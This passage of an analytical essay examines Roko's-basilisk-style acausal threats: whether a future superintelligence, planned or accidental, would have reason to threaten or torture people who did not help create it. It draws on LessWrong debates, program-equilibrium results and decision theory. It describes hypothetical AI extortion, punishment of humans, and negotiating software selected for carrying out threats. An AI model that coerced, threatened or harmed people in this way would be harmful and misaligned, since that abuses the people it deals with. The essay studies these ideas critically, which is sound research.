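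If the trend continues, human influence will probably shift to the people who supply the computing power or who decide whether a system may run experiments unsupervised. A donor who once paid a researcher's salary might then have little influence. The earlier AI systems would have more influence over their successor than almost any human, so a superintelligence that used acausal threats might do better to aim them at those systems.

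### Emergence with no project

Vinge's essay is also a common starting point for stories about a superintelligence that nobody makes. One possible route he listed was that large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He also thought that if enough everyday objects contained small networked computers, our artefacts as a whole might seem to have suddenly woken.

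People would still have laid the cables and made the computers for Vinge's network. He named conditions that seemed to favour the change, including better connections, larger archives and faster machines, and he encouraged researchers to use the Internet as a combined tool of humans and computers. He thought progress on this might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else did. Anyone who believed him in 1993 could have helped by extending the network. His example is therefore closer to the chip factory than to a mind that nobody could have influenced.

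Nobody has useful influence only if the superintelligence arises in a way that no known condition favours. For example, millions of unrelated programs might happen to interact in just the right way, when any other set of human choices would have been equally likely to produce such an accident. People's choices might still make an enormous difference. Vinge compared the coming change to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and conceded that it may not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is". A skier who crosses a steep slope might start the avalanche with her weight, or she might release a small slide that makes a large one impossible. If she can't tell which is more likely, her expected influence is zero, even if her crossing turns out to determine whether the avalanche happens.

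The objection about origin therefore requires only that nobody could have known how to affect whether an unplanned superintelligence came about, not that nobody could have affected it. The agent might later discover that one email caused it to exist, and that a slightly different email would have prevented it. That would be no reason to have threatened the sender, because she could not have known which email would create the agent, so the threat would not have made her more likely to write it.

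### People who try to prevent it

It is often easier to prevent something deliberately than to bring it about. Nobody knows how to make a computer network become superintelligent, but people can prevent it by not building the network. A government could also restrict the sale of powerful chips, or require engineers to keep important networks separate. Even a superintelligence that no one was trying to create could therefore have had a reason to threaten people who tried to prevent the conditions for it.

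Suppose that a limit on computing power would lower an unplanned superintelligence's chance of existing from 50 percent to 40 percent, and that 10,000 campaigners are equally responsible for getting the limit passed. If their efforts add up, each campaigner who stays at home raises the agent's chance by 1 in 100,000. Under the earlier assumptions about responsiveness and how much the agent loses by punishing, it needs an increase of only about 4 in 100 million to break even. Its potential gain from frightening a campaigner into staying at home is therefore about 250 times its expected loss.

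The agent also asks very little of her. She doesn't have to give money or learn to program, and staying at home is easier than campaigning. But she loses whatever protection she thought the limit would provide, and if she believes a superintelligence could kill everyone, that loss may outweigh any threat to her personally.

Vinge doubted that a superintelligence could be prevented. He argued that automation gives such an advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else develops it first. If he was right, the campaigners cannot change whether a superintelligence exists, and the threat would be worth making only if the superintelligence valued an earlier start.

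A policy of punishing obstructors also wouldn't affect most people. Someone who has heard of the possible superintelligence and gets on with her life has obstructed nothing, so the campaigners' case doesn't put her in danger, although she is the target of the threat in the popular version of Roko's story.

### How much influence is enough

The figures in this comparison are all invented. Let *e* be the size of the change that a person's effort would make to the agent's chance of existing, and let *a* be the probability that the change goes the way she intends. If it goes the other way, the chance falls by *e* instead. Her expected influence is then

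δ = ae − (1 − a)e = (2a − 1)e.

Someone who is always right about the direction has δ = e, and someone who is guessing has δ = 0. A punishment policy is worthwhile if δ is above about 5 in 100 million, assuming an even chance that the agent exists without the target's help and the same responsiveness and punishment as before.

| Origin | Person | Size of effect (e) | Chance of the right direction (a) | Influence (δ) | Compared with the threshold |
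|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen goals, open project | Donor who gives $100,000 | 5 in 1 million | 100% | 5 in 1 million | About 100 times higher |
| Chosen goals, secret project | Member of the public | 0 | n/a | 0 | Below |
| Deliberate, unchosen goals | Researcher at a leading laboratory | 10 in 1 million | 90% | 8 in 1 million | About 160 times higher |
| By-product | Investor in faster chips | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0.8 in 1 million | About 16 times higher |
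| By-product | Programmer of delivery software | 1 in 1 million | 51% | 0.02 in 1 million | Less than half |
| Emergence with no project | Anyone | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 0 | Below |

The donor's figure uses the earlier assumption that $10 billion would raise the agent's chance from zero to one half, with every dollar counting equally.

The programmer and the investor have equally large effects, and neither wants a superintelligence. Only the investor crosses the threshold, because the investor has a better idea of the direction of the effect. The programmer would cross it too if she were right about the direction roughly 52.5 percent of the time. So the objection holds for someone whose work has an effect this large only if she knows almost nothing about its direction. It always holds for a person whose effect is smaller than 1 in 20 million, because even perfect knowledge of the direction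 would leave her below the threshold.

If only one target in a million responds to threats, the threshold is much higher, and nobody in the table comes close to it. The agent then has no motive to threaten even the donor to an open project with a chosen goal, so how it came about makes no difference.

### How people are making AI now

Present evidence mostly favours deliberate creation with goals that nobody fully chose. The leading laboratories openly work on increasingly capable AI and prepare for systems that exceed human ability. *The Problem* quotes a 2023 announcement in which OpenAI said it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, a laboratory that reached superintelligence with current methods would have been trying to build a very capable system but would not have chosen the system's goals. Although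 their argument about goals remains in dispute, there is no doubt that people start these training runs on purpose. There is no comparable evidence for a mind emerging from a network without a project to build it.

AI systems also do a growing share of the work, which makes a successor built with little human direction more plausible than it was. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the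 researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. OpenAI adds that its report should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its own successors. By Anthropic's own measure, its model was directing about a quarter of the company's AI research by September, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Researchers from the nonprofit METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But they concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which one of Anthropic's founders acknowledges in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

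### Where the objection holds

People can sometimes affect a superintelligence's creation even when no one is creating it deliberately, as the cases of the chip investor and the campaigners show. They can't if it emerges under no condition anyone could recognise, though that is true almost by definition. The same is nearly true of many superintelligences that arise as by-products, either because people can't tell whether their work helps or hinders the creation, or because AI systems do so much of the work that human help makes little difference.

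The objection fails for a deliberate project whose makers don't control the superintelligence's goals, at least for the researchers and large funders who can speed the project up or slow it down. Current AI development most resembles this origin, so the objection is strongest for the kinds of superintelligence that people have least reason to expect.

An objector could repair the premise by dropping the reference to intention. The new premise would be that people can usefully help to create a superintelligence only if they can tell which acts make it more likely and those acts make enough of a difference. That version exempts the programmer of delivery software and everyone living near Vinge's avalanche from the threat. It also exempts the public when a government project is secret, even though the project's makers planned everything.

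## What the threatened people would have to know

A superintelligence that does not exist yet cannot state its demand or show that it can punish anyone, as a robber can when he tells a cashier how much money he wants and shows her his gun. The people it would threaten have to work out what it would want them to do and whether it would really punish them for not doing it. If they are wrong about what it wants, their fear doesn't help it. If they can't tell whether it would punish them, it has no reason to carry out the punishment.

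People could learn some of what they would need to know from a deliberate project to build the superintelligence, but it seems they could learn none of it if the superintelligence were created by accident. The objection about origin may therefore be stronger here than it was on the question of influence.

### What the agent would want

Roko's readers knew what his AI would want from them, because the institute had made its proposed goal public and accepted donations.

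If a superintelligence arises from an accident that nobody foresaw, people cannot know beforehand what help it would have wanted from them. Suppose a company's delivery software becomes a superintelligence in 2040. In 2030, a woman who worried about superintelligences might have guessed that one would arise someday and want help. But she had never heard of the company, so she could not have guessed that this one would have wanted her to order more parcels.

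Planning doesn't determine what people know, though. The public knows just as little about a superintelligence planned in a secret military programme. And the engineer who found the dangerous software fault knows exactly what the resulting agent would want from him, even though nobody planned it.

### Rival agents

Even if a threatened person knows what one superintelligence would want, another might want the opposite. In early 2026 Horosphere, the forum user who defends the threat, asked on LessWrong for one clear reason why acausal threats do not work. A user called Interstice replied with a story about two possible AIs that hate each other. AI A would torture people who did not help create it, and AI B would torture people who did, so a person would be in danger whether or not she helped A. Interstice concluded that threatening people is pointless, because they have no idea what a future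 extortionist would want them to do.

If A and B can't both exist, everyone who helps A lowers B's chance of existing. So even if B doesn't hate A, it has the same motive to frighten A's helpers as a superintelligence would have to frighten people campaigning to prevent it. Those helpers are also promising targets, because anyone who helped A out of fear has shown that threats work on them.

An older LessWrong comment made a similar point with two equally probable beings. Steve tortures everyone who has heard of a certain thought experiment, and Anti-Steve rewards them for eternity, so the threat and the reward cancel out.

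Horosphere replied that the chances need not be equal. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of existing, B has a 20 percent chance, and each would have a 1 percent chance of carrying out its threat. The woman in the earlier example considers the punishment as bad as losing $1 million. Her expected loss is $3,000 if she refuses to help A, compared with $2,000 from B if she helps. Her own help would shift these chances too little to matter to her. She should therefore help A if it costs her less than $1,000. The two threats would cancel out completely only if they were exactly equal.

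So Horosphere is right about the arithmetic, but the woman also has to know which threat is larger. If she has the two probabilities the wrong way round, helping A makes her position worse even when it requires no sacrifice. Horosphere thought that people could know enough, and compared the problem to chess. Nobody can predict the exact moves of the best chess programs, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that they will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, people might predict that a superintelligence would want to exist, even if they could predict little else about it.

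Interstice answered that people have a good theory of chess and long experience of playing it, but have neither for the decisions of superintelligences. A more specific problem with the comparison is that predicting that a superintelligence would want to exist doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. Perhaps nearly every superintelligence would want to exist, although one commenter thought that some might be miserable and regret it. But if A wants to exist, so does B, and B's wish to exist is what puts A's helpers in danger.

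Another commenter took the argument much further, saying that at least 10^100 possible agents might make threats, so any one of them is too improbable to be worth considering. Horosphere objected that this treats them all as equally likely. A superintelligence that arises on Earth and knows about the people who lived there before it deserves much more attention than an arbitrary one. That seems right. But a threatened person who narrows the list from 10^100 agents to two rival laboratories still doesn't know which one to help.

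### Whether one demand stands out

Horosphere also suggested that the familiar version of the threat might be a Schelling point, or focal point, which is an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock. Far more people have thought about an AI that punishes those who did not help create it than about one that punishes those who did. So if humans and future agents are both looking for the obvious demand, they may settle on the same one.

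Interstice replied that what stands out to a few worried humans hardly affects which superintelligence comes to exist. Horosphere agreed, but thought it might affect what the superintelligence decides to do.

The demand "Help create me" is less obvious than it looks, because "me" refers to a different agent depending on which agent makes the demand. Two friends can use the clock as a meeting place because it is the same clock for both of them. If each had instead decided to wait at "my favourite café", they might not meet. Even if a person knew that every possible superintelligence had settled on this demand, they would still not know which project to support.

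The threatened people could try to get round this by advancing AI in general, to help all the possible agents at once. This can work, as in the earlier example where training might produce any of 1,000 goals and the researcher raised the chance of every possible agent in the same proportion. But it doesn't work when one agent's success excludes another's and the help benefits one more than the other.

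Suppose again that A's chance is 30 percent and B's is 20 percent, which leaves a 50 percent chance that no superintelligence ever exists. A researcher publishes a technique that both laboratories can use but that fits B's methods better. B's chance rises to 23 percent, and A's falls to 28 percent because B is now more likely to be built first. The total chance of a superintelligence has risen to 51 percent, so by any ordinary standard the researcher has advanced AI, but A would have preferred her to do nothing.

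If exactly one superintelligence were certain to exist, nobody could raise every possible agent's chance of being that one, because the chances would always add up to 100 percent. People could still help it exist sooner, whichever one it was, but this would not matter to an agent that only wants to be ahead of its rivals.

Horosphere expected superintelligences to solve this problem by cooperating. Those without human values might agree that whichever of them came to exist would punish everyone who had not advanced AI. Interstice doubted that these superintelligences would be natural allies, because they would probably differ from one another as much as from agents with human values. Interstice also guessed that agents with roughly human values might be the largest single group, since the other agents' values could vary so widely.

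An agreement of this kind would make sense for agents whose chances rise and fall together. It would make less sense for A and B, because A wants the researcher to keep her technique to herself. People would also have to know that the agreement exists, which agents are part of it and what it requires, when they were already struggling to learn such things about even one agent.

The argument from rival agents therefore works against a vague fear that some superintelligence will want help. It is weaker when people have only one agent in mind, as with Roko's small institute or the engineer's software fault. A planned origin can even make the problem of rival agents worse, because when several laboratories are openly racing to build a superintelligence, people know what each would count as help and that helping one may hinder another.

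### Alice reads Bob's source code

Suppose a target knows exactly what the agent would want. She still needs some reason to think that it would punish her.

In LessWrong's example, Alice leaves Bob the money because she has a complete copy of his source code, the instructions that determine everything he will do, and can see from it that he would punish her otherwise.

In effect, she has run the code in her head before Bob exists. If she found that he would not bother to punish her afterward, she would keep her money.

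Suppose there is another possible Bob, whose code is the same except for an extra line on the last page that makes him do nothing to Alice once she has made her choice. If Alice has the complete code, she sees the line and keeps her money. If the last page is missing from her copy, she can't tell which Bob will exist, so she treats both the same way. Either both get the money or neither does, but the Bob with the extra line never has to use any resources to punish her, so he is better off. Alice can work this out, so she should expect the line to be there.

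This is essentially Yudkowsky's point from 2014 that the agent does best if people believe in the punishment and it never carries it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates because she trusts the other, who then defects. A player can rule out this trick only if she knows a great deal about her opponent. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even "if they were deliberately trying to make that happen". He allowed that two AIs might manage to trust each other if they had very good knowledge of each other and badly wanted to cooperate. But he could not see why a human would make the effort in order to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt her. (He also said that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them, so nobody can judge how good they are.)

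Raemon (2023) reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that LessWrong's moderators heard about once a month from a new user worried about this kind of threat, and advised that such threats don't work on humans. A 2026 reply to Horosphere explained the reason more precisely. Some superintelligences might really have to torture a person to get what they want from her, while others might only need her to think that they would. No human understands superintelligences well enough to tell the two kinds apart, so she will behave the same way towards both, and neither gains anything by punishing her.

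Suppose a donor is so frightened that she gives away everything she owns. If she would have given just as much to an agent that was bluffing, she therefore adds nothing to responsiveness, *s*, in the model of the agent's gains and losses. If all targets are like her, or ignore the threat whatever the policy is, then *s* is zero and so is the agent's expected gain from the policy, no matter how frightened they are or how much they could help.

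### What programs can achieve by reading each other

A commenter on Horosphere's essay suggested studying whether acausal blackmail can happen to a computer program, because a program's reasoning has to be fully explicit. Much research already exists on programs that read each other, but most of it is about cooperation.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program to play for him. Each program can read the other before it chooses a move. For the prisoner's dilemma, he gave an example that fits on one line:

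> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $10 under the payoffs given earlier. If one player submits a different program, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

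Players who can read each other's code cannot bluff, because a program that looked cooperative but had a hidden line making it defect would not be identical to the other one. Someone who fears a future superintelligence cannot rule out a bluff this way.

Programs that read each other can make threats work too. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. The programs make the agreed moves if they all match, but if one player submits a different program, the others make the moves that hurt him most.

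His result also applies to a simple version of the story about Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice can pay Bob $1,000 or keep her money. Bob can leave her alone or punish her, which would be as bad for her as losing $1 million and would cost him $100. Alice would rather pay than be punished, so a pair of matching programs can sustain an outcome in which she pays and he leaves her alone. But another pair can sustain an outcome in which she keeps her money and he still leaves her alone. Bob then gets nothing, but he can't secure more than that if Alice won't pay. So even when both sides can read each other perfectly, the theorem doesn't determine whether the threat succeeds.

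Programs that require an exact match are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two of them will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also call these equilibria brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing it with their own, and so treat opponents that act alike the same way.

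Barasz, Christiano and colleagues solved the problem with mathematical proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, even though each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement is provable in the system, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there were a proof of this, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that much from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that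 FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both copies find this proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and states explicitly that the formal system must be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that rely on different formal systems. If its formal system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So one agent can rely on another without being its copy, but it needs the other agent's code, or something just as reliable, as a starting point for the proof.

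Barasz and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, warned against drawing direct conclusions about people from this. Perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and they thought humans' ability to read each other bore only "the slightest analogy" to it. They also found something like the problem of rival agents among programs. No program does best against every opponent, because an agent can punish others for any feature of their code. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects, which rewards behaviour that most opponents would exploit. They added that nobody should expect TrollBot to arise naturally. Horosphere made a similar point, that some demands are much less likely than others.

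### Whether a rough model is enough

Horosphere replied to Yudkowsky that a target does not need to understand most of a superintelligence's mind, because most of it has no bearing on whether the superintelligence would punish her. The argument for punishing people is short, and humans can follow it. If the superintelligence would use the same argument to decide, anyone who has followed it has already modelled the relevant part of its mind.

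*acausal normalcy*, an essay about how agents can reach agreements without communicating, argues that they can write out arguments or proofs about each other, which takes much less computation than simulating each other. FairBot also works by finding a proof, and it can ignore any parts of its opponent's code that are irrelevant to that proof.

The model also partly supports Horosphere, because influencing a target's predictions can be worthwhile even if those predictions are very poor. Suppose 51 percent of targets would help an agent that really punishes people and 50 percent would help one that bluffs. Then *s* is only 1 percent, and 49 percent of targets refuse in either case. With the other numbers as before, a target's help only has to raise the agent's chance of existing by about 2.5 in 100 million. The earlier donor of $1,000 raised it by about twice that much.

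So for Yudkowsky's side to be right, people must be almost completely unable to tell punishers from bluffers, not just bad at it. If half of the targets would refuse whatever the policy, and *s* is below about 1 in 2 billion, then nobody is worth threatening, even someone whose help would raise the agent's chance from one half to certainty. A participant in the 2026 discussion recalled somebody asking Soares whether a superintelligence could really get the relevant probability below something like one in a trillion trillion, and Soares answering that it could. Nobody has calculated such a figure, but there are reasons to think it is extremely low.

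People usually judge whether a threat is a bluff from evidence about the person making it. A robber's hands may shake, or he may be known to have shot someone last year. A superintelligence that does not exist yet provides no such evidence, so a target has only her own reasoning to go on. If she reasons from a rough sketch of the agent, her conclusion applies to the sketch and may not hold for the agent itself. For example, a rough sketch of Bob would leave out the short line on the last page of his code that reverses what he does.

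Horosphere considered whether a superintelligence might work through the argument for punishment in a sealed-off part of its mind, exactly as a human would, and then disregard the conclusion. Horosphere replied that if the superintelligence could logically disregard the conclusion, the human must have been wrong to accept it. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the human find out whether her conclusion is right, because a sound argument and one that the superintelligence will disregard look the same to her.

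If someone proved that every sufficiently rational agent carries out threats of this kind, the threatened person would only need to know that the agent was rational, which is reasonable to assume of a superintelligence. Nobody has proved this, and the example of Alice and Bob suggests that a proof would need further assumptions. Alice and Bob knew each other's programs perfectly, yet the threat could either succeed or result in no payment.

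### Which origins would make an agent readable

Alice could read Bob's code before he existed because the code already existed. Deliberate creation is the most obvious way for a superintelligence's code to be available in advance. Developers might announce that they were going to build a superintelligence, publish its goal and its complete method for making decisions, and then build exactly that. Outsiders could check whether it would punish people for not helping. They can't do this with a superintelligence that emerges from a computer network to everyone's surprise, so the objection about origin is right that the two cases differ in an important way.

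But people can build a superintelligence on purpose without making its goals readable. When developers grow a system instead of designing it, its goals depend on weights that do not exist until training produces them. Before then, an outsider could at most read the training procedure and the data. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even the developers can't predict the system's goals from these. A laboratory can publish the goals it hopes the system will have, but this doesn't show which goals it will actually have. Even a perfect method of reading goals from finished weights would come too late, because people have to decide whether to help create the agent before the weights are finished. When they decide, they can learn little more about its goals than if it were going to be created by accident.

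People could also predict what an accidentally created superintelligence would do, though this is far-fetched. Suppose a company publishes the complete code of a simple planning program for its warehouses. A mathematician proves that with enough computing power the program would become a superintelligence and would punish everyone who had read her proof and not helped it get that power. The company doesn't believe her and keeps adding computers to speed up its deliveries. Nobody is trying to create a superintelligence, but everyone who follows the proof knows what this one would want and what it would do to them if they didn't help.

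The best version of the objection is therefore about legibility, meaning whether people can find out enough about the agent in advance, and not about whether it was created on purpose. A superintelligence has no reason to threaten people who can't work out what it would want from them or whether it would really punish them.

This version succeeds where the objection about purpose failed, as with the investor in faster chips, whom an accidental superintelligence seemed to gain by frightening. If she can't tell an agent that would punish her from one that wouldn't, she will barely respond to the threat, and the agent gains nothing by having the policy. The same is true of a researcher at a laboratory that is openly trying to build a superintelligence by current methods. Anyone who relies on legibility to dismiss threats from accidental superintelligences therefore has to dismiss most threats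 from planned ones too.

AI systems that help build a superintelligence may be an exception. They might have access to far more of its design than any human could follow and be much better at predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky's doubts were mainly about humans, and he thought two AIs might be able to know each other well enough. A superintelligence could then have a motive to threaten the systems that build it, even if no human intended them to build it.

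## Why an agent that already exists would carry out the punishment

Suppose a superintelligence comes into existence and learns that a woman who knew it was possible did nothing to help. It can't change her decision now, so if it punishes her, it gives up some value k and gains nothing.

An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore does not punish her unless doing so has some further effect, such as frightening people who could still oppose it. This is true whether people built it on purpose or by accident. Its origin may have affected the baseline p or her influence δ, but neither affects what it should do now.

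Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, also gives the agent no reason to carry out the threat. An agent following it chooses the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. This agent already knows that it exists and that the woman refused, so learning that it had used resources to punish her would only be bad news.

A causal reasoner might rewrite itself into an agent that carries out threats, because it can see the advantage of being known as one. But Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that, by its own standards, a causal reasoner should rewrite itself only for dilemmas that lie ahead and continue to reason causally about any already under way. Suppose the agent first runs in 2040 and the woman made her decision in 2030. A rewrite in 2040 can influence people who observe the agent in 2041, but it can't influence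 her decision. So a superintelligence that starts out as a causal reasoner won't begin punishing people for their past decisions just because it improves itself.

If it punishes her anyway, its resolve to do so has to come from somewhere else. Its makers might have given it that resolve on purpose. A selection process might instead have favoured agents that had it, or the agent might be updateless and have reasoned its way to it, and neither of these requires anyone to have intended the result.

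### Makers who install the resolve

The makers could program the agent to punish everyone who didn't give money to their project, and tell the public they had done so. This would be an ordinary threat, like that of a man who tells his neighbours he has trained his dog to bite anyone who doesn't pay him. The dog doesn't need to gain anything by biting, because the man makes the threat and collects the money.

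Suppose 1,000 frightened people give $1,000 each. The makers receive $1 million even if the project would have succeeded just as soon without the money, so the threat can benefit them even when δ is zero. The machine bears the loss k, possibly after the makers have died. The makers might do better still by announcing the rule and never installing it, since a machine that punishes people could be dangerous to them too. But the public can also call the police, which it can't do against an agent that doesn't exist yet.

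Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a designer can change what an agent cares about instead of giving it an unusual decision theory. His example is a man so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than pay her. Even if he reasons causally, he refuses to pay, because refusing gets him what he wants. Similarly, the makers of a superintelligence might make it value punishing non-helpers at 2k. It would then gain k overall from each punishment, and would punish without any thought of influencing the past.

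People can also deliberately make software resolved to carry out its threats without meaning to build a superintelligence. A lender might train debt-collecting software to carry out every threat it makes, so that borrowers take it seriously. If the software unexpectedly became a superintelligence, it might keep carrying out its threats. With current methods, it is perhaps more likely that developers would build a superintelligence on purpose and give it such a resolve by accident, since developers who can't choose a system's goals probably can't install a reliable rule about punishment either.

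### A process that favours it

An agent can come to carry out its threats without anyone designing it to, if agents that do so outperform agents that don't. Suppose a company keeps whichever of its negotiating programs earn the most. One program always carries out its threats, which loses it $10 each time the other side holds out. But the other side gives in eight times out of ten, and the program then earns $100. It averages $78 per negotiation, while a program with a record of backing down makes nothing from its threats. Nobody at the company wanted vengeful software, but after enough rounds most of its programs will be ones that carry out their threats.

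Schwarz suggests that something similar could have happened in human evolution. Vengeful people seldom attract blackmailers, so natural selection could have favoured vengefulness without favouring any unusual decision theory.

An accidental superintelligence could therefore plausibly have some kind of resolve, but probably not the kind that Roko's threat requires. The negotiating programs profited from threats that the other side had received. A program that spent $10 punishing a stranger who had never dealt with it would have earned nothing in return, so the company would have been less likely to keep it.

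The habit could still spread beyond the situations that produced it, as the human liking for sweetness extends to sucralose. The agent might then punish people who had never heard from it. But those people could hardly have foreseen that the habit would spread this way. The spread would therefore raise q, the chance that the agent carries out the punishment, while leaving s, the chance that the policy changes what a target does, close to zero.

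### An agent that reasons its way to it

Functional decision theory gives the most detailed account of how an agent could have a reason to carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced it as a successor to ideas such as timeless and updateless decision theory. As in timeless decision theory, the agent chooses the output of a mathematical function that others may also compute or model.

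Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both show 7,336 when they add 6,288 and 1,048, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence and contrast it with coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Functional decision theory can be applied to a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, which is as bad for him as losing $1 million. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether he is lying. A causal reasoner who reached the city would keep his money, since she has already rescued him. The driver usually detects this and leaves him behind, so he loses $990,000 on average. If she is equally good at recognising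 honest people, a man who would pay loses only $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1 percent chance that she misjudges him. A functional decision theorist pays, because the driver's prediction in the desert depended on the same function that determines what he does in the city.

An updateless superintelligence could defend its punishment in a similar way. The woman made her decision in 2030 partly by predicting what it would do in 2040, so it asks which policy would have had the best results if she had predicted that policy correctly.

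But the hitchhiker pays a driver who did rescue him, whereas the superintelligence loses k only when a target has refused, after its policy has already failed with her. The superintelligence is more like the person who hands God $5 after the coin lands heads. If only one target in a hundred responds to threats, the superintelligence knows that a target who refused is one of the other 99. It punishes her because a policy of letting off everyone who refuses would have given nobody a reason to help.

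An agent can reason like this even if no one planned it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species arriving independently at the same correct decision theory, much as humans and aliens might both discover arithmetic. If the correct theory is updateless, an accidental superintelligence might find it as easily as a planned one. But an agent that started out as a causal reasoner might never switch to it, because it would judge the alternatives by causal standards, under which punishing the woman is a waste.

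Even an agent that accepted functional decision theory would have trouble applying it here. The theory requires the agent to imagine that a mathematical function gave a different output from its actual one, which is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what else would then change is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The agent could easily work out that two calculators adding those numbers would both show the different sum. But a frightened donor's idea of the superintelligence is mostly guesswork, so the agent could not easily tell whether her decision depended on its policy at all.

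### Whether a policy can affect the agent's own existence

The hitchhiker's policy matters because the driver predicted it. If a superintelligence arose by accident, perhaps nobody predicted anything about it, and its policy might then not have affected whether it came to exist.

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) tests this idea with a game. A player sees $100 in each of two boxes and may take both boxes or only Box B. Before he chooses, he learns that a god called Prometheus created him. Prometheus looked through many blueprints for human embryos and created only those he predicted would grow into people who take only Box B in this game. His predictions were very good, though not perfect.

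A causal reasoner takes both boxes because he already exists and $200 is better than $100, but a functional decision theorist who values existing takes only one, "logic-ing" himself "into existence" as HonoreDB puts it, because Prometheus's decision to create him depended on what he would do now.

HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors had children, so it may seem that anyone who takes only Box B should also have as many children as possible, even when that means cheating, rape or murder. HonoreDB finds this repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

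Several commenters replied that natural selection doesn't predict anyone. A man exists because his ancestors reproduced, and they would have done so whether or not he has children. One commenter compared this to the smoking lesion, another standard puzzle, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually also gives them cancer. Refusing a cigarette would not remove the lesion, so a functional decision theorist who wants to smoke does so. Similarly, a man's genes may have influenced both his ancestors' behaviour and his own desire for children, but he can decide against children without changing what his ancestors did.

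Another commenter argued that a person who exists already knows that his parents had a child, so he can't lose his existence by choosing differently. HonoreDB answered that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes whenever a player can see what is in them. That seems correct, because the player in Prometheus's game is just as certain that he exists, so this certainty can't distinguish the two cases. They differ because Prometheus examined how this player would decide, whereas natural selection acted only on a person's ancestors.

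HonoreDB also pointed out that a predictor doesn't need a mind. An evolutionary process might learn from copies of every human mind that ever existed and then fill the boxes accordingly: "it doesn’t know it’s a predictor, but it sure acts like one". AI training could work like this. Suppose developers test a system in a simulated world where it has already taken power and finds someone who didn't help create it. The test runs the same decision function the released system would use, so whether the developers keep the system can depend on its policy, even if they think they are only testing delivery software.

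This seems unlikely to favour a punisher, though. Developers who watched a system torture someone in a test would probably discard it, so a policy of punishing would make the system less likely to exist.

Schwarz constructed a case called Procreation, which has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory had recommended against having children, his father might not have had him.

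Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to the man, a life with children 70, and never existing 0. Suppose also that he would have had a 50 percent chance of existing if functional decision theory had recommended against children. A functional decision theorist values the recommendation to have children at 70 and the one against at 50, so he has children and is miserable. A causal reasoner takes his existence for granted, compares 70 with 100, and stays childless.

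Schwarz concludes that functional decision theorists have much worse lives than causal reasoners in this case. Defenders of the theory call the comparison unfair because the father follows functional decision theory whichever theory his son follows. If the father had followed the same theory as his son, causal fathers would have stayed childless, and few causal sons would exist to have the better lives. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* rejects arguments from such payoffs, because rational people will sometimes do worse in a world rigged against them.

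A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story can't be extended backwards. If the father had children only to secure his own existence, then so did the grandfather, and so on. Eventually some ancestor must have had no such reason and stayed childless, so none of the others would exist. Schwarz replied that the situation is possible because he never meant the link between father and son to be perfect.

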